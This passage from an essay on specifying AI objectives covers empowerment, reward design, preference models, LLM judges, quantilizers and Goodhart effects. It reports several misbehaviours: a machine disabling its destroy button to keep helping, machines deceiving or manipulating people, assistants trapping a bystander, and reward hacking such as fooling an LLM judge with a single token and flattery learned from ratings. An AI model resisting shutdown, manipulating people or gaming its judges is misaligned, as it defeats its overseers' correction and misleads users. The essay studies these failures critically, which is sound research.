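Because the measure allows for mistakes, it doesn't always favour more options. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one. With ζ at 2, her power peaks at 2.4 bits, when she has 19 options. With 100 options she picks the right one only 17 per cent of the time, and her power falls to 1.5 bits, whereas her empowerment would be 6.64 bits. For the same reason, the machine sometimes asks for confirmation. If a person answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent, one confirmation raises the discounted chance of success from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly.

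The experimental evidence is thin. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from most of the squares. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. The result is encouraging, but the simulation included only one person, so it didn't test the formula for sharing power between people.

### Options that nobody wants

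In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that maximising empowerment can leave a person unable to achieve anything she cares about. In their example, a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work. One set lets the person reach any of four goals. The other is a board of seven switches that don't help her reach any of them.

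The person acts for three steps. With the board, she can flip one of the seven switches or none at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the useful controls, she can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore gives her the board, and adding switches widens the gap without limit.

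Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people can find the option they want. If someone scrambled the buttons in a lift that serves ten floors, the passengers' empowerment would stay at log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 bits, since each button would still lead to a different floor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about how much information an outcome gives about a person's goal. In their example, swapping two controls reduces the success rate from 90 per cent to zero, but the outcome still gives 0.9 bits of information about the goal.

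Their remedy is to measure whether people can achieve goals, as Heitzig and Potham do. With the four goals, this measure correctly ranks the useful controls higher. But someone must supply the list of goals. If every final arrangement counted as a goal, the switchboard would make 64 goals achievable and the useful controls only five, so the robot would choose the switchboard again. Leaving switch patterns off the list, or giving them little weight, requires some knowledge of what people want, which the proposal was meant to avoid. It may not require much, since a rough list of plausible human goals is easier to write than a full account of how good each outcome is. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise: the machine gradually learns which goals are likely and weights them accordingly. They also warn that designers could choose a convenient but inaccurate set of goals.

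### Helping one person at another's expense

A machine that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help a user on a five-by-five grid that also contained a bystander. They then checked whether the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the percentage of 100 random layouts in which this happened for each type of assistant.

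| What the assistant could do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In others, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box would not have helped the user. An assistant that acts at random is a debatable baseline for cases like the second. It may free the bystander by accident, so even an assistant that did nothing could count as disempowering her.

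The comparison with goal inference suggests that the problem comes from serving only one person, rather than from empowerment in particular. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated her movements as interference. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop her.

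An obvious remedy is to include everyone's empowerment in the objective. Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the user's in 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. Heitzig and Potham's formula also includes everyone, with the parameter ξ determining whose power takes priority when people's interests conflict. Both methods require information about who is affected and what each person can do, which is hard to get for an assistant whose actions affect thousands of strangers.

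### Manipulation and the off switch

A machine could also increase people's measured power by changing the people. One of Cannell's critics imagined a machine that first makes its owner want power more, so that he later acquires more resources than he otherwise would. Cannell replied that a machine more capable than its owner could acquire the resources for him. That seems right for money, but not for things the owner has to do himself, such as getting enough sleep. When a person's own habits limit their options, changing the person may well be the most effective plan, and the measure wouldn't penalize it.

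Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their machine might deceive people about one another. If everyone would cooperate only if they falsely believed that everyone else would, that belief would increase what they could achieve. They suggest penalizing the machine for the difference between how people believe others will behave and how the machine expects them to behave.

Their analysis of a machine with a pause button and a destroy button is more worrying. In a simplified model, the machine usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to use it too often or considers its own help too valuable. It usually disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive people of its help. So a machine that overestimated its own usefulness would resist correction just when people most needed to correct it. Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only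 when they increase aggregate human power, and that it isn't clear whether they are undesirable. But the machine measures that power itself, and people would want the destroy button partly in case its measurements were wrong. A possible repair is to make the machine assume a small probability that it will start acting at random or even reducing people's power. Heitzig and Potham propose this to limit people's dependence on the machine, but it would also give the machine a reason to keep the destroy button working.

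### The cost of computing the measure

The formula for empowerment is short, but evaluating it can take an enormous amount of computation. With five actions, there are about 10 million sequences of ten steps and 95 trillion of twenty. On a grid, one can instead count the squares within reach, but there is no such shortcut for a person's options over the next ten years. Computing Heitzig and Potham's measure requires a model of the world and a prediction of how each person would behave for each possible goal. They can compute it exactly only in small problems and expect to need learned approximations elsewhere.

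Approximations are also proxies, and an optimiser can exploit their errors. Du and colleagues' variance, for instance, is 25 for two equally likely positions ten metres apart but only about 0.08 for a hundred positions spread over a single metre. A machine that maximised it would offer the first choice over the second, even though the first amounts to 1 bit and the second to 6.6. Such errors matter less for occasional measurement than for training. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a measure of how much power the users of a deployed system retain. It needs only records of which goals people pursued and which they achieved. They recommend it for monitoring but warn against using it as a reward, because training on a measurement corrupts it.

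### Values that concern outcomes

People value much besides having options. A patient in constant pain might gladly take a drug that ended the pain but left her too drowsy to drive, cook or work. If freedom from pain counts as one goal among a thousand, taking the drug reduces her power. A defender of this objective can reply that the machine should offer her the drug and let her decide, since having it available only adds to what she can achieve. That is a good answer for a competent adult, and it means nobody has to tell the machine how bad pain is.

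The answer is much weaker for those who can't make the choice. A baby, a dog or a man with advanced dementia can't weigh up a treatment, yet it matters a great deal whether they suffer. Even competent adults sometimes choose badly. Cannell mostly accepts that people with more power might use it to produce a worse future than a machine that fully shared their values would. Whether that is a reason to prefer such a machine depends on whether anyone can build it and on how much people value making their own mistakes.

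## Using human judgement to build and correct the function

People have to tell a machine that pain is bad before it can protect a man with advanced dementia from it. They can do this through a reward function, a list of aims, choices between outputs, written principles or corrections to an existing score. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most research takes its reward from a standard benchmark, although in real applications how the reward is specified is a major factor in whether a project succeeds. Roy concludes that no single method suits every application.

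### A written reward as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function usually has certain situations in mind and checks that the machine behaves well in them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the machine treat her reward function as evidence of what she wants, and interpret it in light of those situations. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass, and wants it to keep off the grass. Her reward doesn't penalise lava because she never expected the robot to meet any, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava.

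The true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. The robot works out how probable each set of weights w is:

probability of w ∝ prior probability of w × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

∝ means "is proportional to". φ lists the average feature totals of the behaviour that Alice's reward produces in training, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true weights. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. β is how good a designer the robot assumes she is.

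For example, suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, each step subtracts 1, and the training map has a six-step route over grass and a seven-step route over dirt. Alice can write a reward that leads to the grass route or one that leads to the dirt route, and she writes the second. If she dislikes grass enough to value that route 3 lower, the grass route is worth 1 to her and the dirt route 3. With β at 1, she would then choose the second reward with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88 per cent. If she doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth 4 and 3, and the probability is 27 per cent. A robot that initially considered the two possibilities equally likely would now be 77 per cent sure that she dislikes grass. With β at 3, it would be 95 per cent sure.

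No training route crosses lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect w·φ or Z(w). The robot therefore can't learn anything about lava from Alice's reward. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to each lava square being worth −5, 0 or 5. On a new map, the direct route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and a detour over dirt takes eight.

| Value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
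|---|---|---|
| −5 | −4 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |

A robot that maximised the average reward would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. Their robot instead takes the detour, because that route has the best worst case.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point, or baseline, for reward. If an option is worth zero under every candidate reward, the robot picks it unless another option is better under all of them, so an arbitrary choice of zero can determine what the robot does. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparison with a baseline as one way to compute a cautious policy. In the 2017 tests, the best baseline was the average behaviour in training, perhaps because the test maps closely resembled the training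 maps.

The tests used small grids in which lava covered 5 per cent of the squares. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when each terrain had its own feature. It also did well in a harder version, where it received 50 sensor readings per square, none of which stood for lava. Both the cautious robot and the literal robot did worse when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot went wrong because the program sometimes classified lava as a target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because Alice's reward now depended on the program's classifications, which are not a weighted sum of the sensor readings.

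The main objection is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the two squares in the table were gold instead of lava, the robot would make the same detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer questions, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops. They also say that the method can't work well unless the candidate rewards include a reasonable approximation to the true one, and that it doesn't model systematic errors by the designer. Outside a grid world, nearly every situation is new in some respect, so a very cautious robot might have to ask questions constantly.

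### From a list of aims to a formula

Someone who can't write a reward function may still be able to say what a task is for. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes how to turn such statements into a weighted sum. For a self-driving car, people might start with "avoid traffic", "avoid tolls" and "drive smoothly". Asking why each matters leads to the more basic objectives of saving time, saving money and keeping passengers comfortable. The designer then chooses a measure for each, such as trip time in seconds, trip cost in dollars and a passenger's satisfaction rating.

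The next step removes redundant measures. The designer draws a diagram of which measures affect which, and can drop a measure if the reward already covers everything that directly affects it. If jolting and cabin temperature were the only things that affected passenger satisfaction, and measuring them cost 1 and 2 while a satisfaction survey cost 10, the reward would use jolting and temperature. A standard algorithm quickly finds the cheapest set that covers everything.

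This substitution depends on a complete diagram. If the navigation voice also annoys passengers and the designer forgot to include it, the substitute reward omits something the survey would have picked up. The substitution also rewards causes instead of results, and a machine can pursue a cause long after it has stopped producing the result. A weighted sum also treats a higher temperature as always better or always worse, but passengers want a moderate one, so the designer would have to measure the distance from a comfortable temperature instead.

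Finally, people choose between invented trips, and their answers determine the weights. With two measures, each question can halve the range of possible values. If a minute is worth somewhere between 0 and 64 pence to a passenger, and she prefers saving ten minutes to saving £3.20, then a minute is worth more than 32 pence to her. Six such answers narrow the range to a penny. With n measures, the number of questions grows roughly as n × log(n/ε), where ε is the permitted error. For ten measures and an ε of 0.01, that is about 100 questions if the constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2.

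Each answer permanently rules out some weights, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. Contradictory answers would reveal that someone has made a mistake, but the procedure prevents them, which Shi and Knox consider an advantage. If each of 100 answers has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.6 per cent. Mistakes would matter less if people made them only when two trips were almost equally good, because the remaining weights would then still be close to the true ones. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the procedure would work with real passengers.

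### Choices between outputs

The usual way to fit a reward model allows for mistakes. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a logistic formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 0.5, the model predicts that a person will pick A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or 82 per cent. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made more probable. If the person picked A, training widens the gap between the scores slightly, in proportion to the 18 per cent chance the model gave to B. If she picked B, training narrows the gap, and the adjustment is more than four times as large. Over many comparisons of the same two answers, the gap settles where the predicted percentage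 matches the percentage of comparisons in which people picked A. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula in 1952 to rank things by comparing them in pairs. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human choices, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to train language models to follow instructions. To build a reward model today, a developer typically takes a trained language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a single score. AI judges now make many of the comparisons. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the choices. A reward can also combine several sources. For a coding agent, *Consequentialist Objectives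 and Catastrophe* mentions the number of tests passed, a score learned from human judgements and a written constitution.

The formula measures how reliably people prefer one answer to another, which can be very different from how much better that answer is. If 95 per cent of people choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, the gap between the scores is ln(95/5) = 2.94. If one of two medical answers recommends a dangerous dose, but most people don't notice and only 60 per cent choose the safe answer, the gap is ln(60/40) = 0.41. The reward model would then penalise the spelling mistake about seven times as much as the dangerous dose. Hiring doctors to judge the medical answers would help, but they are expensive, and for some questions no rater knows enough.

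### What behaviour can't reveal

The logistic formula assumes that people tend to choose what they value and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a machine can't infer people's values from their behaviour without some assumption of this kind. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner would produce the behaviour that the machine has observed. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because the result holds even if the machine can already predict everything the person will do.

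A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy gambling, or he may want money and misjudge the odds. A helpful machine would buy him more tickets in the first case and open a savings account in the second, but his purchases are the same in both. They also fit the theory that he wants to be poor but always acts as if he wanted to be rich.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory that fits, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here because some absurd theories are simpler than the sensible one. One is that the man wants nothing and merely behaves as he does. Another is that he wants to do exactly what he does at every moment. Both require little more than a description of his behaviour, while the sensible theory also has to separate his aims from his biases. Reversing both the aims and the planner gives a theory with the opposite reward function that is about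 as simple as the original. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since a theory's simplicity depends on the programming language it is written in.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the possible harm is large. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the maximum possible regret. Their proof uses an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

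Their remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about people's aims or planning that observation can't supply. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions. A machine could try to learn these from what people say about one another. But speaking is also behaviour, so the machine would have to assume that people usually mean roughly what they say, which seems reasonable. People can still train a useful reward model, but the theorem means that no amount of choice data can test everything the model relies on.

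### Raters who like to be agreed with

The assumption that raters prefer true answers is particularly doubtful. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken opinion to a correct one. If 70 per cent of raters choose the answer that agrees with the user, a reward model learns to score agreeing answers higher by ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. Collecting more choices from similar raters makes the estimate of this bias more precise but does not remove it.

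In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Raters would give better evidence if they checked each answer against a reliable source before rating it, but this would take much longer than pressing a button.

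### Written principles and rubrics

Developers can also write down what a good answer should do and have a language model judge answers against that description. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic gave a model pairs of answers and a principle from a short list they called a constitution. The model chose the answer that better fitted the principle, and the researchers used its choices in place of human comparisons about harmfulness to train the reward model.

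A rubric is usually more specific. It lists criteria for judging answers to one question and gives each a number of points. For a patient with chest pain, it might give 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance, 4 for asking when the pain began and −6 for advising her to wait until morning. A program uses a language model to check the answer against each criterion separately. It then adds up the points and divides by the maximum possible score, which is 14 here. An answer that recommends an ambulance but doesn't ask when the pain began scores 10/14, or 0.71. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical conversations, works this way with criteria written by doctors.

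Rubrics have improved training in areas where no program can check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) found that rubric rewards worked better on medical and scientific questions than asking the judge for one overall rating. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) describes a model trained on checklists extracted from users' instructions. Of the methods compared, only this one improved the model on every benchmark tested. A likely reason is that "does the answer mention an ambulance?" is an easier question for a judge than "how good is this answer?"

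But the judge can still be wrong about easy questions. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that language models judging answers to reasoning problems often accepted a reply containing only a colon or an empty opening such as "Thought process:". A system in training could produce such a reply by chance, be rewarded for it and then produce it more often. The list of criteria can also be flawed, even if the judge applies it perfectly. A medical answer can meet ten criteria by mentioning ten things, so badly ordered that the patient can't find the one that matters. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the medical model kept improving on its training criteria long after its score on a separate medical test had begun to fall.

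A better judge would correct the first kind of error but not the second. Developers can add a criterion against each exploit they discover, which works well for exploits that are easy to describe. It is harder to write a criterion against answers that are technically complete but useless.

### Correcting an average from a sample

People can measure how far an automatic judge is wrong without rating every output themselves. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many automatic scores with a small random sample that people have checked:

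corrected average = judge's average on all outputs + (humans' average − judge's average) on the sample

If the judge averages 0.80 on all outputs, and on the sample it averages 0.82 while the humans average 0.70, the corrected average is 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.82) = 0.68. This is slightly lower than the humans' average because the judge scored the sample higher than the full set of outputs, which suggests the sample was slightly better than usual.

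The method can save a lot of human time. If people score 400 outputs and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, their average score has a standard error of 0.4/√400 = 0.02. If the differences between the human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.01, as long as the judge has scored far more outputs than people have. Without the judge, people would have to score about 1,600 outputs to get the same precision. But if the judge's scores were unrelated to the human scores, the basic method would be less precise than ignoring the judge.

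The correction applies to the average, so it doesn't identify which outputs the judge overrates. Subtracting 0.12 from every score wouldn't change which output scores highest.

The correction also stops being valid once the system is optimised further, because the sample no longer represents the system's outputs. Optimisation moves the system towards outputs that the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. After more training, the judge might give an average score of 0.90 to outputs that people would rate at 0.60. The old correction would reduce this to 0.78, which would look like a clear improvement on 0.68 even though the true average had fallen. A fresh random sample would reveal the decline, so a developer who relies on this method has to pay for new human checks throughout training. Those checks will still contain any mistakes that the raters share.

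### Updating the objective as the machine acts

Regular checks also let a person change the objective itself. In the scheme that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, a person looks at the state of the world at fixed intervals. She can then give the machine a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the machine off. Without further assumptions, these checks don't guarantee that she avoids a loss, because between two checks the machine could destroy a large amount of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it counts. She can rule out a loss only by switching the machine off immediately.

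Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the machine is efficient, which means that it reduces an omitted feature only to free resources for the features in the proxy. The person includes the features where a little more of the resource would add the most value at that moment. They prove that, near the current state, every gain in such a proxy is also a gain in true value. The person must return before the machine has moved too far for this to hold, so a faster machine needs more frequent checks.

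Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows why the timing of checks matters. The world starts with happiness at 4 and beauty at 2, for a total value of 6. Beauty has the higher sensitivity, so the person makes it the proxy, and the machine raises it by half a unit a day while giving up as little happiness as possible. After three days, happiness is at 3.12 and beauty at 3.5, and the total has risen to 6.62, almost the maximum. Happiness now has the higher sensitivity, so a person who checks every day will switch the proxy to happiness. If the person checks only once a week, the machine will reach maximum beauty halfway through the fifth day, before the first check, with happiness at zero and the total at 4.25.

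Marklund and colleagues propose a less structured scheme called online learning of human preferences. The designer would comment on the machine's behaviour, and the machine would query her about outcomes it was uncertain of and gather more evidence of her wishes from its surroundings. She would no longer need to know which features matter most at each moment, as she does in the other scheme, but the machine would need to detect when its own estimates were uncertain. If its reward model were wrong about an outcome but highly confident, the machine would have no reason to query her. Marklund and colleagues don't prove that continual updating would prevent a catastrophe, and they leave it to future research to find the conditions under which it would. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do have a proof, but it requires a person who knows how much every feature matters and a machine that never wastes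 anything.

Neth suggests a less demanding version, in which the person only needs to know whether true value is rising or falling. The person builds the best proxy they can, lets the machine pursue it and stops the machine when they notice that things are getting worse. They then try to build a better proxy and start again. Neth acknowledges that true value might fall from the beginning, so the procedure doesn't guarantee an improvement.

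All three proposals work best when harm appears quickly and is easy to reverse. If a machine recommends a drug whose side effects take ten years to develop, people's reactions in the first nine years will lead it to keep recommending the drug. The proposals also require a machine that lets people change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make this an explicit condition of their solution.

### When the judges come to care about the metric

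Correcting a proxy requires people whose judgement remains independent of it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases where a simplified metric replaces someone's richer values. A woman might buy a step counter for her health and, a year later, walk round her kitchen at midnight despite a fever to reach 10,000 steps. Neth agrees with Nguyen that metrics distort people's values, but doesn't think this settles whether metrics are bad on balance.

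Value capture could make a faulty judge look accurate. Suppose the raters in the earlier example work with the automatic judge for a year and come to rate long, confident answers as highly as it does. Their average on the same sample rises from 0.70 to 0.82. The correction then falls to zero, and the developer concludes that the judge needs no more checking, even though it hasn't changed.

The same figures could have an innocent explanation, because raters sometimes learn from a good judge. An inexperienced rater might discover that the long answers contained warnings she had been overlooking. To find out which explanation is right, the developer could keep a second group of raters who never see the judge's scores, and ask both groups to explain their choices. Such a group is much harder to find for a metric that a whole society uses. For example, most adults who could say whether exam results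 are a good measure of education were graded by exams as children.

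## Limiting how hard the function is optimised and leaving the choice to people

Judges who stay independent of a metric are hard to find, and each check takes time, so designers also try to limit the harm an undetected error in the function can do. They can keep the system close to a base policy, or use the function only to shortlist a few candidates and let a person make the final choice.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

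Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a system called a *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It ranks everything a base policy might do by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from it at random in the same proportions as the base policy. If the base policy is a model of how people act, the quantilizer behaves like a compromise between a person and a maximiser, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015).

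The paper's example is a machine that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose ordinary traders' actions cause a crash once in 1,000 cases, and count a crash as a harm of 1. If the most profitable action would cause a crash, a maximiser takes it every time. A quantilizer's expected harm has an upper limit, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the short proof. Let p be the chance that the base policy takes a particular action. Discarding everything outside the top fraction multiplies the chance of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so:

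quantilizer's chance of taking the action ≤ p / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm the action does, and adding up over all actions, gives:

quantilizer's expected harm ≤ base policy's expected harm / q

With a base harm of 0.001 and q at 0.01, the limit is 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1, or one crash in ten cases. The quantilizer reaches this limit only if every action that causes a crash is in the top 1 per cent. If the proxy score were unrelated to crashes, the harm would stay at 0.001.

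A smaller q gives higher scores but a weaker guarantee. The following table assumes that the base policy's scores follow a normal distribution and that its expected harm is 0.001.

| q | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the base policy's | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 |

Moving from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the gain in score by about half but multiplies the possible harm by ten. At 0.001 the possible harm reaches 1, which means a certain crash, so the guarantee no longer offers any protection.

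Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher average score under the same limit on expected harm. Suppose a designer wants expected harm to stay within 100 times the base policy's, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. The system must never take any action more than 100 times as often as the base policy does, because that action might be the only harmful one. The highest average score under this restriction comes from taking the top-scoring actions 100 times as often and taking no others, which is what a quantilizer with q at 0.01 does.

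Best-of-n sampling has the same limit. An answer can win only if it is among the n drawn, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of getting it in a single draw. The expected harm from picking the best of 100 answers is therefore at most 100 times the base policy's. Neither method is very vulnerable to a thin spike like the one Cross and colleagues built into their proxy. If the base policy lands on the spike once in a billion cases, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 lands on it at most once in ten million.

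### Poor base policies and repeated choices

The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If ordinary traders caused a crash once in 50 cases, the limit on the probability of a crash with q at 0.01 would be 2, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. A base policy can also be harmless but useless. If a robot's base policy is to move at random, even the top 1 per cent of its movements would include hardly any that make a cup of tea.

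The proof also requires that harm is never negative. Suppose the proxy misses a benefit of 1,000 in half the base policy's actions and a harm of 1,000 in the other half. The average missed harm is zero, but every action in the top 1 per cent could be one of the harmful ones. Carey shows that the quantilizer gives the best guarantee when there is a limit to how far the proxy can underrate an action. If there is instead a limit only to how far it can overrate one, either imitating the base policy or maximising the proxy gives a better guarantee. If neither error has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

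In Carey's experiments, quantilizers learned from people's play in three simulated tasks. One was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey treated this as behaviour the designer didn't want. In all three, the quantilizers did better on the true reward than a system trained to maximise the proxy, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, a hopping robot whose proxy rewarded leaning forward. In the pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Scarce data may be part of the reason, since the top 1 per cent of the 380 recorded games is about four games.

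Acting many times in a row is a more serious problem. Suppose traders buy a certain company's shares on one day in 100, at random, and the market crashes only if someone buys them ten days running. The chance of a crash over ten days is one in 10²⁰ under the base policy. But if buying those shares ranks in the top 1 per cent of actions every day, a machine that quantilizes each day's choice separately will buy them every day and cause a crash. The machine multiplies the chance of buying by 100 each day, so over ten days it multiplies the chance of the whole sequence by 10²⁰.

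The designer can avoid this by having the machine rank complete ten-day plans and choose from the top 1 per cent. The chance of a crash is then at most one in 10¹⁸. However, a single factor of 100 now has to cover all ten days, or an average of about 1.6 a day, so the machine can improve on ordinary trading much less. The problem is milder if the harms of different days simply add up and don't depend on earlier choices, because the limit then applies to each day and so to the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises this case to settings where each action changes the situation for the next.

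### Penalising distance from the base policy

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually subtract a penalty from the proxy score instead of fixing a top fraction. The system maximises:

average proxy score − β × KL(new policy, base policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, training then produces this policy:

new chance of an action ∝ base chance × e^(score/β)

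This penalty doesn't limit how much more often the system takes any one action. Suppose β is 1 and an answer that the base policy gives once in a million times scores 30, while all others score 0. Since e³⁰ is about 10¹³, the new policy gives that answer almost every time. The penalty is only ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, less than half of the 30 points gained. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 would give that answer at most once in 10,000 times.

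Still, moderate pressure is often better than none. Suppose a base policy for medical advice gives a useless answer half the time, with a true value and a proxy score of 0. In 49.9 per cent of cases it gives a useful answer, with both equal to 1. In the remaining 0.1 per cent it gives a persuasive but dangerous answer, with a true value of −10 and a proxy score of 3. The table shows how the average true value changes as the penalty weakens and the pressure, measured as 1/β, rises.

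| Pressure (1/β) | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −3.81 |
| Unlimited | −10 |

Light optimisation pressure mostly replaces useless answers with useful ones. As pressure rises from zero, true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true value across the base policy's actions, which is about 0.22 here. If that covariance is positive, a small enough amount of pressure must increase true value.

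*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* contains a general theorem of this kind, called Goldilocks' law. The baseline is the best policy available to a designer who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. However few bits of information about the true reward the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some amount of optimisation pressure, does better than this baseline. The theorem requires that several policies look equally good to the uninformed designer but sometimes turn out to differ. It guarantees only that a suitable proxy and amount of pressure exist. It doesn't show how to find them, and the improvement may be tiny.

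### Errors with heavy tails

Even a strong penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are sometimes enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a single day can account for much of a year's losses.

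If scores are heavy-tailed, a system can raise its average score by very rarely producing an answer with a very high score. For example, raising the chance of a score above t to 10/t adds about 10 or more to the average. The table compares the divergence this causes for a heavy tail, where the base policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, and a light tail, where it is e^−t.

| Score t | New chance of exceeding t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
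|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, a gain of 10 requires a divergence of about 10, whatever t is. With the heavy tail, the divergence required falls towards zero as t grows. In the last row, the system acts exactly like the base policy 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its average true value can hardly have changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed and the errors make the score heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence, but have a true value no higher than the base policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although "catastrophic" here means only that the optimisation fails to increase true value.

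The same lack of progress affects quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues also studied systems that pick at random among options scoring above a threshold. If a heavy-tailed error is independent of true value and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true value back to where it started. Almost all options above a very high threshold are there because of their error. The limit on harm still holds, but the extra risk brings no gain in average true value.

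Their other results are more favourable. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise it as far as one likes. This can fail when errors are not independent of true value. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of true value, but it makes errors only on options of middling quality. The highest scores then go to middling options that the proxy overrates, and strong selection brings average true value back to zero, where it began.

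Kwa and colleagues also tested two publicly available reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models overrated, and calculated that using the best example 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a divergence of about 13.4. These results are only mildly reassuring, because both models were fairly small and the search covered a minute part of the possible text. They also don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on true value.

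They acknowledge that training may never find the policies in their theorem, because many others also score well. Capping the score would prevent the problem but create another where extreme results matter. A trading system that treated every loss above £1,000 as a loss of £1,000 would have no reason to avoid bankruptcy.

### Penalising the states a system reaches

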